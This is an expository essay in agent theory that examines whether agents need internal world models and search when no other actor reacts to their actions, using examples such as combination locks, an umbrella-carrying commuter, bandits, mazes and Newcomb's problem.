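# Whether agents need internal world models when the environment does not respond to their actions

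## The claim and the ideas it uses

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on what it observes, such as an animal, a thermostat, a chess program or a person. A common view is that a capable agent carries an internal model of the world and consults it before acting. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces this idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them first. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they work, ask when an agent needs such a model. One answer is that an agent needs internal state and a predictive model mainly because other actors react to what it does, and that where nobody reacts, acting well is only a matter of search.

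A lock's pins move when a burglar pushes on them, but the lock has no aims and doesn't learn from his attempts. If he fails on Monday, he faces the same lock on Tuesday, so he can try one thing after another until something works. A poker player who does this teaches her opponents how to beat her. The effect of a raise depends on how they interpret it, so she has to keep track of what they have seen and guess what they will do.

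The mathematician Norbert Wiener made much the same distinction in *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter from the 1950s. He described disorder, the scientist's enemy, as a stupid devil. Understanding it may take all our resources, but unlike a poker opponent, it never changes its policy just to confuse us. Wiener concluded that a physicist's best moments govern his work, whereas a chess player who makes one mistake faces an alert opponent ready to exploit it. He did not suggest that the physicist could do without memory or theory, so drawing a claim about models from his distinction requires further argument.

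That argument is reconstructed from parts that appear in different places, and it has no founding text. It has three theses. The reactivity thesis is that agents need internal state and predictive models because of reactive actors, meaning other agents who change their behaviour because of what this agent does or what they expect it to do. The search thesis is that without reactive actors, acting well is only search. The optionality thesis is the conclusion that a world model may be convenient in such surroundings but is not necessary. The argument conflicts with active inference, a theory from neuroscience that puts a probabilistic model at the centre of every agent.

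The theses are less closely connected than they look. If reactive actors are only one of several reasons an agent might need a model, nothing follows about locks. The optionality thesis requires the stronger claim that they are the only reason. A single case of an agent that needs a model with no reactive actor around would refute both that claim and the optionality thesis. The search thesis could survive such a case, because the search might have to run inside a model. Someone can therefore accept that only search remains and still deny that the model is optional. Concluding that the model is optional requires the further premise that the agent can feasibly search by trying things out in the world itself.

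### The loop of agent and environment

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the kinds of goals an agent might have, provides a compact notation for these ideas. The notation uses four sets: environmental states E, observations O, internal states I and actions A. Four maps connect these sets, with names adapted from the OODA loop, a model of decision-making. The symbol Δ stands for a probability distribution over the members of a set, so each map can involve chance.

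- observe: E → ΔO. The state of the environment yields an observation, which may leave a great deal out.
- orient: O × I → ΔI. The agent combines the new observation with its old internal state to get a new internal state.
- decide: I → ΔA. The internal state yields an action.
- execute: E × A → ΔE. The action, together with the present state of the environment, yields the next state.

For example, a machine that opens three-digit combination locks receives only the signal "open" or "closed" and keeps a counter. The environmental state is the secret code and the current position of the dials. After the machine dials 416, the observe step delivers "closed". The orient step takes "closed" and 416 and produces 417. The decide step turns 417 into the act of dialling 4-1-7, the execute step moves the dials, and the loop begins again.

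A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability distribution over actions. A policy specifies how the agent behaves after each history but not what happens inside the agent.

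Internal state is whatever an agent carries from one moment to the next that can change how it acts on the same observation. It enters the loop through orient. If orient ignores the old internal state, the agent responds only to the present observation. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *Acting with Reasoning*, call such a system purely reactive (a different sense of the word from "reactive actor") and contrast it with a robot that keeps a running estimate of its own position, which it updates from its own movements. The limiting case in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* is "twitch-bot", an imaginary device with no sensors and a single internal state that only twitches. The lock machine does have internal state, since it receives "closed" hundreds of times in a row and dials a different number each time.

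A world model, more narrowly, is internal structure from which one can predict the agent's surroundings or the results of its possible actions. The counter is not a world model, because it would run through the same numbers if someone cut the cable to the lock and fed the machine the signal "closed" forever. An engineer who reads 417 on the counter can infer that the lower settings have failed, but that inference relies on the engineer's knowledge of locks, which the machine lacks.

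A second machine has a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden conditions of the world given everything observed so far. It starts by assigning each code a probability of 1/1000. After 000 to 416 have failed, it assigns zero to those and 1/583 to each of the rest, so it can predict how likely any setting is to open the lock. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* shows that the ideal agent in the standard theory of decisions under partial observation fits the four maps in the same way, with I as the set of all such distributions and orient as Bayesian updating. If the second machine breaks ties by choosing the lowest remaining number, it dials the same settings in the same order as the first, so the two machines have the same policy even though only the second has a world model.

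Other writers define world models differently. The Shanghai laboratory's paper finds no consensus on the definition, and distinguishes writers who value the models mainly for understanding the present situation from those who value them mainly for predicting what comes next. Zhu's definition includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu also observes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every competent policy counts for that reason, the optionality thesis is false by definition. The narrower definition leaves the thesis open to investigation, but it still covers both passive forecasts of how events will unfold and predictions of what will follow if the agent acts in a certain way, which Zhu distinguishes.

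Search is finding a good action or plan by generating candidates and evaluating them, either in the world or in a model. The counting machine searches in the world without a model, because it evaluates each candidate by dialling it. It also seems possible to use a model without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski gives the example of a guided missile, which may use a simple world model to track its target but steer by explicit formulae, without comparing candidates. Demski is unsure whether real missiles work this way. A chess program typically uses both a model and search.

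### Four meanings of "need"

Whether an agent needs a model depends a good deal on what "need" means. In the strictest, logical sense, an agent needs a model only if nothing could behave as it does without one. This is almost never true, because a look-up table can reproduce any policy. The table has one row for each possible history of observations, and each row gives the action the policy would produce. A device that records its observations, finds the matching row and carries out the action behaves exactly as the original did, however skilled the original was, without predicting or comparing anything. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Alex Altair, 2024) makes the general point that any well-performing policy could have a table version.

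The word "almost" is there for two reasons. An agent that runs forever would need an infinite table, and the table itself might contain a model if "model" includes anything that an outsider could reconstruct from the agent's behaviour. The table also doesn't remove the need for internal state, because the device has to remember what it has observed to find the right row.

A weaker claim is that an agent needs internal state or a model to perform as well as possible. A machine with no memory can open the combination lock by dialling at random. If all codes are equally likely, this takes 1,000 tries on average, whereas the counter takes about 500 and never more than 1,000. So opening the lock doesn't logically require internal state, but opening it as quickly as possible does. Since the example contains no reactive actor, it counts against the reactivity thesis's claim about internal state.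 It doesn't count against the claim about models, because the counter does exactly as well as the belief state. In general, a table of the best responses will perform as well as the best agent that uses a model. Arguments about optimal performance therefore tend to establish what an agent's actions must depend on, but not what mechanism produces that dependence.

An agent's internal machinery starts to matter once memory or data are limited. With ten possible observations per step, a table for histories of twenty steps needs 10^20 rows, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. Altair limits the length of a policy's description, which excludes tables because they grow so quickly. Altair also suggests requiring success in a wider class of environments, since a finite table has no rows for situations that its maker left out.

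Thane Ruthenis, in *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, tries to locate the point at which stored responses give out. The agent in this argument holds a limited stock of observations paired with good actions, spread as widely as possible over the situations it might meet. Ruthenis assumes that the more alike two situations are, the likelier it is that an action that does well in one does well in the other. The agent can then get by on copying or blending, so long as something similar enough is in stock. Let ⟨d⟩ be the average distance from a random situation to the nearest one in the stock. Let g(r) be the greatest distance at which a borrowed action still secures a fraction r of the value the agent could have obtained. The stock is inadequate when

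⟨d⟩ > g(r).

Beyond that point the agent has to work out what situation it is in and compute a response, and Ruthenis concludes that it comes under pressure to model its environment accurately. This is more a plausibility argument than a usable test. Ruthenis calls the functions unwieldy and does not know what measure of distance would make the assumption hold.

Two features of Ruthenis's argument still bear on the three theses. First, the inequality compares the variety of situations with the size of the stock and does not involve reactive actors. Second, Ruthenis treats the need for a model as the firmer result and does not infer that the agent must also search, since it might get from situation to action more as a calculator does. This is nearly the reverse of the search thesis. One of the illustrations, however, gives some support to the reactivity thesis. Ruthenis suggests that shuffling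 all the galaxies beyond the solar system would hardly change the best plan for a newly created, very powerful AI, but that replacing its human makers with aliens would change the plan from the outset, because the AI would have a different society to deal with.

The last meaning is that evolution or training favours agents with models, whether or not the agents strictly need them. Ruthenis stresses that evolution and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) both work in increments, so each intermediate stage has to be useful. These processes might therefore nearly always produce a model that an agent could do without, because it is the easiest route to good behaviour, yet might never produce a valuable model if a half-built version is useless.

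### The agent structure problem

Researchers in agent foundations are interested in this because they want to know what they can infer from a system's behaviour. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth's 2022 version, which concerns systems that steer far-away parts of the world, made the question popular, and he offered a bounty for progress on it, according to *Agent structure problem*, a summary by the research group Dovetail. Dovetail argues that if the implication mostly holds, we can observe a system's behaviour to put a bound on how agentic its internal structure is. If the implication fails, there can be systems that perform reliably across many environments without being agents in the structural sense, and these might be safer to build.

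Altair's working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three components. A world model starts with no information about the environment and is updated with observations. A planning module selects candidate actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes. A representation of the agent's values is then used to choose among those outcomes. Altair imagines testing whether good behaviour implies this structure by running every policy in a large class through every environment in another class, then discarding the policies that score too low or take too long to describe. Altair hopes the remaining policies will look more and more like agents as the runs get longer, the required score rises and the limit on description length falls, provided the limit still leaves room for real agents. Altair has no theorem and does not claim even a conjecture in the strict sense, because central terms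 such as "structure" are still undefined.

The question of reactive actors arises in choosing the class of environments. Altair wants a diverse class and uses mazes to show what goes wrong without one. If every environment is a maze without loops, and only reaching the end matters, then the rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds, though it contains nothing much like an agent. Altair's explanation is that a class of such mazes is too simple. A defender of the reactivity thesis could reply that the rule works because no maze changes its layout to block a wall-follower. The example fits both explanations, since the mazes are alike in the relevant way and also do not react to whoever walks through them. Separating the two explanations requires environments that vary a great deal but do not react.

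## What it can mean that an environment does not respond

Even in a maze whose layout never changes, each step a walker takes changes where she is and what she sees next. Whether the maze "responds" to her depends on how we define the word, and the claim about models and search changes with that definition.

The execute map from the previous section can be written as a probability. Let P(e′ | e, a) stand for the chance that the environment moves to state e′ when it is in state e and the agent takes action a. An environment is passive if the action makes no difference to this chance:

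P(e′ | e, a) = P(e′ | e) for every e, e′ and a.

### Five cases

The simplest environment is static in the strict sense that it never changes. However often someone guesses the number of sweets in a sealed jar, the number stays the same. Formally, P(e′ | e, a) is 1 when e′ = e and 0 otherwise. "Static" sometimes means only that an environment's state stays the same as long as no agent acts on it, as in *A Multi-agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (2014). A sliding puzzle on a table is static in this weaker sense, although every push changes it.

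Other environments change by themselves. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's weather and a good deal of chance, but not on whether a commuter takes an umbrella. The weather therefore meets the passive condition, as the jar of sweets does.

When the response is mechanical, the action affects the next state, but the environment follows fixed laws and has no aims and does not learn. The probabilities of the next state depend on the action, while the rule that gives them stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of kicking a rock down a hill. The kicker has to consider the rock's mass and the slope, but the rock does not try to help or hinder him. The entry describes this as acting "parametrically on a passive world", so its use of "passive" is broader than the condition above and includes environments whose next state depends on the action.

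The same entry describes a traveller choosing between a bridge where falling rocks would kill him with a probability of 10% and one where cobras would strike him with a probability of 20%. It groups the cobras with the rocks because cobras don't conceal their habits from a person studying them. Even an animal can therefore count as part of the mechanism, as long as the traveller can treat its behaviour as fixed odds.

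Actors that adapt to past actions are different, like the poker players who learn how an opponent bets. Online learning, the theory of making repeated choices without assumptions about how the world produces the outcomes, has exact definitions for this. In each round a player picks an action and suffers a loss, which an imagined adversary has set. In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023), an oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence of losses in advance, possibly at random. An adaptive adversary chooses each day's losses at the start of that day and may base them on the player's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, express the distinction as an equation. Let fₜ give the loss in round t as a function of all the actions up to then. The adversary is oblivious if

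fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ)

for all possible actions, so that swapping the player's earlier actions for any others leaves the present loss unchanged. Without this restriction the adversary is adaptive. At rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who seals all her moves in numbered envelopes before the match is oblivious, however much she wants to win. An opponent who counts how often the player has chosen rock is adaptive.

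An environment can count as an adaptive adversary even if it contains no opponent. According to Arora and colleagues, a cost for switching actions fits the definition, since the loss then depends on the previous action. A factory machine that takes an hour to reset whenever the operator changes products is "adaptive" in this sense. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) classifies adversaries by memory, from zero rounds for an oblivious adversary to infinitely many for a fully adaptive one. A switching cost needs a memory of one round. Similarly, *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) uses "reactive" for environments whose observations may depend in any way on past observations and actions, whether or not another agent is present.

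The translation also works in the other direction. If the environmental state includes everything the rock-paper-scissors opponent remembers, and she updates her play by a fixed rule, then P(e′ | e, a) describes her as well as it describes a puzzle. She is then a mechanism with a large hidden state. An opponent who remembers the player's last ten moves can be in 3^10, or 59,049, different states, and each further move she remembers multiplies the number by three. The equations therefore do not distinguish a mechanical response from an adapting actor. A defender of the reactivity thesis has to explain what about actors creates a need for models, beyond the fact that their behaviour depends on earlier actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) suggests one candidate, which is that other learners keep changing while the agent learns, so a policy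 that fits past data goes out of date.

A predicting actor responds to what it expects the agent to do, perhaps before the agent has done anything. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful driving presumably comes out better, because the harm it prevents outweighs the lost time. But once such cars are common and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers may start to cut them off, making journeys much longer. The experiment misses this effect because it varies the car's actions while other drivers' expectations stay the same. The paper therefore lets transitions and rewards depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action.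 In the notation used here, P(e′ | e, a) becomes P(e′ | e, a, π).

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, shows how much this can matter. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs and let the player randomise. If she takes only the opaque box with probability p, that choice earns her 10p on average, and taking both earns her 10p + 5. Taking both is thus worth 5 more whatever p is. But the average payoff of her whole policy is

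p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is never to take both.

The player's act doesn't change what is in the boxes, so a test of the passive condition that compares one act with another would not detect the predictor. Ruling predictors out also requires that neither the starting state nor any later change depends on the policy. The definition of an oblivious adversary has the same gap. Losses that someone has written down in advance can't depend on the player's actual moves, but the writer may have read the player's algorithm first. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, describe environments that can go further by simulating the agent and responding to what it would have done. Reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) usually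 assumes that the environment is fixed independently of the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) observes that policy-dependence violates this assumption. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary model is still enough if the predictor guesses the action directly, with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee.

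### Two readings of the claim

On a strict reading, an environment does not respond if nothing the agent does affects its later states. This covers the jar of sweets and the weather. On a loose reading, an environment does not respond if it contains no actors that react to what the agent does. This reading also includes mazes, locks and rocks.

The reactivity thesis needs the loose reading because it has to cover locks as unresponsive environments, even though a lock's dials move when someone turns them. The search thesis is easiest to defend on the strict reading, because a passive environment can leave the agent with nothing to plan. Someone who establishes the search thesis for the weather and then applies it to a maze has switched from the strict reading to the loose one.

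An extreme example from Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows how broad the loose reading is. An agent's first action takes it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0, and it can never move from one to the other. No actor reacts to the agent, and a very simple law connects its first action to its fate. The agent can't learn by trial and error because it gets only one trial. A model doesn't help either if the agent has no evidence about which action leads where, and Hutter concludes that no single agent can do well both in this environment and in one where the actions' outcomes are swapped. If the agent does have some evidence, though, working out the consequences before acting is more valuable than it is with a lock, which allows another attempt.

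### What follows from the passive condition

Suppose that an environment is passive, that the payoff at each moment depends only on the present state and action, and that the agent's actions don't affect its observations. Write r(eₜ, aₜ) for the payoff at moment t and hₜ for everything the agent has observed by then. Since actions influence neither states nor observations, every combination of eₜ and hₜ has the same probability under every policy. The expected total payoff over n moments is therefore

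E[r(e₁, a₁) + … + r(eₙ, aₙ)] = Σₜ Σₕ P(hₜ = h) Σₑ P(eₜ = e | hₜ = h) r(e, aₜ(h)),

where aₜ(h) is the action that the policy chooses at moment t after observing h. Each of these choices appears in exactly one term of the sum, and changing it leaves all the other terms as they were. So the agent gets the highest total by maximising each term separately. After observing h, it should take the action a with the highest value of

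Σₑ P(eₜ = e | hₜ = h) r(e, a).

In other words, the best choice at each moment is simply the one that is best for that moment.

Suppose carrying the umbrella causes the commuter 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5. He should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above one in five. Monday's decision doesn't affect Tuesday's, so he has no reason to consider the week as a whole.

The derivation removes the need for planning but not for prediction. The expression he maximises contains the probability of each state given what he has observed, and he has to decide in the morning about rain in the afternoon. If he could see the afternoon's weather before leaving, each probability would be 0 or 1, and a simple rule ("if wet, take umbrella") would do. But he can't, so his best choice depends on what the morning sky indicates about the afternoon. Whether a model or a look-up table produces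 his behaviour, it has to use the connection between morning skies and afternoon rain.

Hutter's work on universal intelligence, which studies an idealised agent meant to do well in any computable environment, contains a purer case. An agent guesses the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sequence continues in the same way whatever the agent guesses. Hutter observes that maximising all future reward here is the same as greedily maximising the next reward, and that the agent never has to give up reward to explore. He calls environments passive when the agent's output doesn't influence them, and adds in a footnote that the reward does depend on that output. If a stricter definition also ruled out influence on the reward, the agent's choices would make no difference to how well it did. The agent in Hutter's example only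 has to predict the next digit, without planning ahead or considering an opponent.

### Environments that are partly passive

The commuter can decide each day independently only because his umbrella is always at hand. If he can leave it at the office, Monday's choice affects what he can do on Tuesday, so he has to think ahead. The weather still does not respond to his actions, but the umbrella's location is a state that they change.

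Most practical tasks have this mixed form. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* describes a program that buys toilet paper for a household. It tracks the stock in the cupboard, which its orders change, and the price, which one household's orders presumably do not affect. One possible rule is to buy four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are left and the price is below 90% of the average for the last 20 days. To follow this rule, the program has to store past prices or a running average. Like the lock machine's counter, this is internal state that the program needs even though no other actor is reacting to it.

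Researchers call the part of such a problem that the agent cannot influence an exogenous input. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give a formal definition. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a series of decisions in which the next state depends on the present state and action.) They split the state into an endogenous part x, which the agent's actions affect, and a series of exogenous inputs ξ. At each step, chance determines the next input ξₜ, with probabilities that may depend on earlier inputs but not on the action. The endogenous part then changes by a known rule,

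xₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ),

where sₜ combines the present endogenous state with the inputs seen so far. Their main application is a cloud-computing company that assigns virtual machines to servers. Placing one machine doesn't affect what customers request next, but later requests can strongly affect how good the placement turns out to be.

Because the requests do not depend on the placements, the company can replay a record of past requests against any policy and calculate in hindsight what it should have done. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't need to explore by trying different actions. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) calculate how much this lowers an upper bound on regret, the payoff an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy. When the agent already knows how the endogenous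 part works, the leading term in their bound is smaller than in a standard bound by a factor of √(SA), where S is the number of endogenous states and A is the number of actions. With 100 endogenous states and 10 actions, the factor is about 32.

None of this removes the need to plan. Maran and colleagues give the example of a reservoir whose level l changes according to

lₜ₊₁ = lₜ + qₜ − aₜ,

where q is the natural inflow and a is the amount of water that the operator releases. Water released today is not available tomorrow, and water kept back may cause an overflow if it rains. The operator's best release depends on future inflow as well as on the present level, so she has both planning and prediction to do, and still no one is reacting to her.

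Treating something as exogenous is often an approximation. The inflow in this example is net of evaporation, which depends on the water's surface area and so can depend on the level the operator has chosen. Maran and colleagues therefore restrict the example to reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. Likewise, they treat share prices as exogenous for a small investor. But a large fund that sells heavily moves the price, and other traders may notice and change their behaviour.

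### When actions decide what the agent learns

The derivation required that the agent's actions affect neither the state nor what the agent observes. The second condition can fail while the first holds. The standard example is the bandit problem, in which a player faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown odds and can pull one lever at a time. Her choices don't change the odds, but they determine what she learns, because she sees only the result of the lever she pulls.

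Suppose a player can choose between two machines. She knows that machine A pays 1 unit with probability 0.6, and that machine B is equally likely to pay 1 unit every time or never. If she has only one pull, A is better, because its expected payout is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. If she has ten pulls and always chooses A, she can expect 6. If she tries B first and it pays, she stays with it and earns 10. If it doesn't, she switches to A and expects 5.4 from the remaining nine pulls. Her expected total from trying B first is therefore (10 + 5.4) / 2 = 7.7. So with ten pulls, the machine with the better expected payout on the first pull is not the best one to start with, even though the odds never change and nothing reacts to what she does.

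The derivation fails at P(hₜ = h) because what the player has observed by the fifth pull now depends on which levers she pulled before. Each choice therefore affects later terms of the sum as well as its own. She has to plan for what she will know, although the odds themselves don't require planning. By contrast, the reservoir operator's releases change the water level but not what she learns about the rain.

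Whether the bandit counts as passive depends on what the state includes. The odds meet the passive condition. In the four-map notation, however, observations come only from the environmental state, so the state must also include the machine's display. Pulling a lever changes the display, so under this description the bandit gives a mechanical response. The bandit would also not count as passive if passivity were defined by observations rather than hidden states.

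An agent can learn from its payoffs, but that doesn't always make the problem a bandit problem. When Hutter's digit-guesser says 0 and receives no reward, it knows that the digit was 1, so it learns the digit whichever guess it makes. But when a lock with a thousand settings stays closed, the agent learns only that one code is wrong. Arora and colleagues distinguish a full-information player, who observes the loss every action would have brought, from a bandit player, who observes only the loss from her own action. Someone betting on a horse race has full information because she sees where every horse finishes. An adversary can be oblivious in either setting, so the absence of reactive actors doesn't determine whether an agent must experiment to learn.

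The terms in the table are the nearest equivalents in the literature, and several of them cover more than one case.

| Case | Example | Formal condition | Nearest established terms | Reading of "does not respond" that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Sweets in a sealed jar | The next state is always the present state | Passive environment | Strict and loose |
| Changes by itself | Weather | P(e′ ∣ e, a) = P(e′ ∣ e) | Passive environment, exogenous input, oblivious adversary | Strict and loose |
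| Mechanical response | Sliding puzzle, reservoir level | P(e′ ∣ e, a) varies with a, under a fixed law | Endogenous state; adversary with limited memory, as with switching costs | Loose only |
| Actors that adapt to past actions | Poker players who learn | The response depends on the history of actions | Adaptive adversary | Neither |
| Actors that predict the agent | Drivers who know how a self-driving car behaves | States or payoffs depend on the policy π | Newcomblike decision process | Neither |

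## The argument that only search remains

The search thesis has to hold for locks and mazes, where the agent's actions have effects, as well as for the weather, where they have none. A step-by-step reconstruction of the argument needs four premises:

1. If nothing reacts to the agent, the worth of each plan is fixed before the agent acts.
2. The agent therefore only has to find the best plan.
3. Finding the best plan is search.
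4. Search does not require a predictive model.

The search thesis follows from the first three premises. Adding the last premise gives the optionality thesis, that a world model is convenient but not necessary.

### Plans that an agent can follow blindly

According to the course slides *Solving Problems by Searching*, the solution to any problem in a known, deterministic and fully observable environment is a fixed sequence of actions. The agent carries out this sequence, called an open-loop plan, without looking at new observations. Ljunglöf (2013), in slides based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, gives the example of a tourist in the Romanian city of Arad whose flight leaves from Bucharest the next day. Her solution is a list of cities: Arad, Sibiu, Fagaras, Bucharest.

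To see why a list is enough, let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. From a known starting state s₀, the first two actions lead to

s₁ = T(s₀, a₀) and s₂ = T(s₁, a₁) = T(T(s₀, a₀), a₁),

and so on. The agent can work out every later state from the starting state and its own actions, so looking around on the way gives it no new information. If some clever policy reaches the goal by responding to observations, the agent can run that policy on paper, write down the actions and follow the list instead.

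Classical planning is the best case for the argument, but it requires much more than the absence of reactive actors. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence*, limit their chapter on it to fully observable, deterministic, static environments with a single agent. Poole and Mackworth, in the planning chapter of their own *Artificial Intelligence*, also exclude outside events that change the environment, such as weather. Some of these conditions can fail even when there is no other actor, and Ljunglöf lists the results. If the agent can observe nothing, the solution is still a sequence of actions, provided one works. With chance or partial observation, the solution becomes a policy or a plan with branches. If the state space is unknown, the task becomes exploration.

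The textbook result also does not support the premise that search needs no model. In *State Spaces*, Poole and Mackworth define a state as containing everything needed to predict the effects of an action, and they assume that the agent knows those effects. The function T is therefore a world model, and *Solving Problems by Searching* describes search as simulating actions until one reaches the goal. The tourist, for example, uses a map to find her route before she starts driving.

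An agent that never looks depends on its model more than one that does. In *Acting with Reasoning*, Poole and Mackworth describe the extreme case of a model so good that the agent can ignore what it perceives, and point out how quickly small errors build up. If a robot's wheels are 1% larger than its model assumes, the robot will be a metre off after travelling 100 metres. A driver can follow the finished list of cities without a model only because someone else has already used one to produce the list.

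### The best plan in hindsight

When chance affects the outcome, a plan's value has to mean its expected value. The premise that each plan's value is fixed in advance is then true of any environment with fixed laws. But each policy also has a definite expected payoff against many reactive actors, such as a poker player who adapts by a fixed rule or the predictor in Newcomb's problem. So this premise can't explain why reactive actors in particular would create a need for models.

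Another advantage of a passive environment is that a record of outside events shows how well a different plan would have done, as in Sinclair and colleagues' work on virtual machines. A record of a poker game doesn't show this, because different bets would have led the other players to respond differently.

For the commuter, carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5. Over ten working days he has 2^10, or 1,024, possible plans for when to carry it. If it rained on three of those days, the best plan was to carry it on exactly those three, for a total of 3 units of annoyance. A computer with the weather record could find this plan by checking all 1,024, so planning in hindsight is indeed only search.

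On the first morning, though, the record doesn't exist. Suppose the commuter knows only that each day has a 30% chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella every day costs 10, and never carrying it costs 15 on average, so the best he can do is to carry it every day. With hindsight his average cost would be 3. In general, if ξ stands for the outside events and r(a, ξ) for the payoff of plan a when they occur, then

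E[maxₐ r(a, ξ)] ≥ maxₐ E[r(a, ξ)].

The left side is the average payoff of someone who chooses after seeing the record, and the right side is the best expected payoff for someone who has to choose beforehand. Here they are −3 and −10. A weather forecast would narrow this gap, but a faster computer wouldn't.

In the premise that the agent only has to find the best plan, "best" can therefore mean best given the actual weather or best given what the commuter knows. The plan that is best given the actual weather is fixed, but he has no way to identify it. He can identify the other plan, but only by using probabilities of rain or a rule that someone has already fitted to them.

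Old records can supply such a rule. A designer can search last year's data for a policy that would have done well and install it in a machine, which then needs no model of its own as long as this year resembles last year. The designer still needs a model to calculate what would have followed from actions that nobody took. Sinclair and colleagues can do this calculation because they know how a placement changes the state of the servers.

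### Leaving a maze without looking for a route

The wall-following rule from *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is a better example for someone who thinks models are optional. At each junction the walker turns left if she can, otherwise goes straight on, and turns right only if she can do neither. At a dead end she turns round. If she can feel the walls beside and ahead of her, she doesn't need a map or even a memory. In a maze without loops, a full circuit takes her through each passage once in each direction. Such a maze with 100 cells has 99 passages, so she reaches the exit in at most 198 steps.

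It is unclear whether she is searching. She never compares two routes or asks how good one is, though an observer could describe her walk as a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) defines search differently, as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Listing and checking every option is just the brute-force version. Wall-following doesn't count as search by this definition either, because it only solves mazes.

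The premise that finding a good plan is search is too strong as a description of what the agent does while it acts, but more plausible as a claim about where good rules come from. Abram Demski observes in *Selection vs Control* that a search process often designs an effective controller, as when natural selection shapes an animal or training shapes a neural network. Although the walker compares nothing herself, her rule may have come from someone who compared many rules.

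The example depends heavily on the maze, which is a problem for the optionality thesis. If the maze has loops, the wall-follower may circle a free-standing block of wall forever. If speed matters, 198 steps may be far too many when a map would show a 20-step route. Most importantly, wall-following works only if she can walk back out of every dead end. In the delivery example in *State Spaces*, a robot can go through each doorway in only one direction, so a wall-following robot could enter a room and have no way back, even though neither the doors nor the walls respond to its actions.

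### A lock that allows three mistakes

The combination lock with 1,000 settings is similarly forgiving. Someone who works through a list of codes, instead of guessing at random, cuts the average number of tries from 1,000 to

(1 + 2 + … + 1000) / 1000 = 500.5.

A model wouldn't reduce it further, because each failure eliminates one code and reveals nothing about which of the others is right.

Now suppose the lock seals itself permanently after three wrong tries. Working through the list succeeds with probability 3/1000, or 0.3%. Guessing without memory succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.2997%, so the counter is almost worthless too. To have a reasonable chance, she needs some way to evaluate codes without dialling them. If she learns that the code contains the digits 1, 4 and 7, only six codes are possible, and three tries succeed half the time.

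She now has a belief state, which assigns a probability of 1/6 to each of six codes and zero to the rest. More generally, if p₁ is the probability of the likeliest code, p₂ that of the next likeliest, and so on, then m tries succeed with probability

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ.

When m is 1,000, this sum is 1 whatever the probabilities are, so knowing them can only save time. When m is 3, whether she succeeds depends almost entirely on them. If she has no evidence about the code, modelling will not help her.

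A rusty lock that breaks on the fourth attempt would present the same problem, though nobody designed it to break. So the problem does not depend on a reactive actor behind the lock, even though a defender of the reactivity thesis might point out that locksmiths build such seals because they expect burglars.

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* gives a useful way to describe the difference between the two locks. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile, excluding any that exceed a reference weight. With a balance scale, she can compare each rock with the reference, discard those that are too heavy, and compare the rest with the best rock so far. This is search in the world. Alternatively, she can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers. This is search in a model, and afterward she still has to find the actual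 rock.

Wentworth doesn't think either method is always better. The balance requires fewer assumptions, whereas the spreadsheet can go wrong if the scale drifts or someone mixes up the rocks. But the spreadsheet's owner can prepare it before she knows the task and reuse it for other tasks. One commenter makes this advantage more precise by supposing that she ranks the rocks in advance. With 1,000 rocks, ranking them takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and each new reference weight then takes about 10. Going through the unranked pile takes up to 1,999 comparisons each time, so in the worst case ranking takes fewer comparisons overall after about six reference weights.

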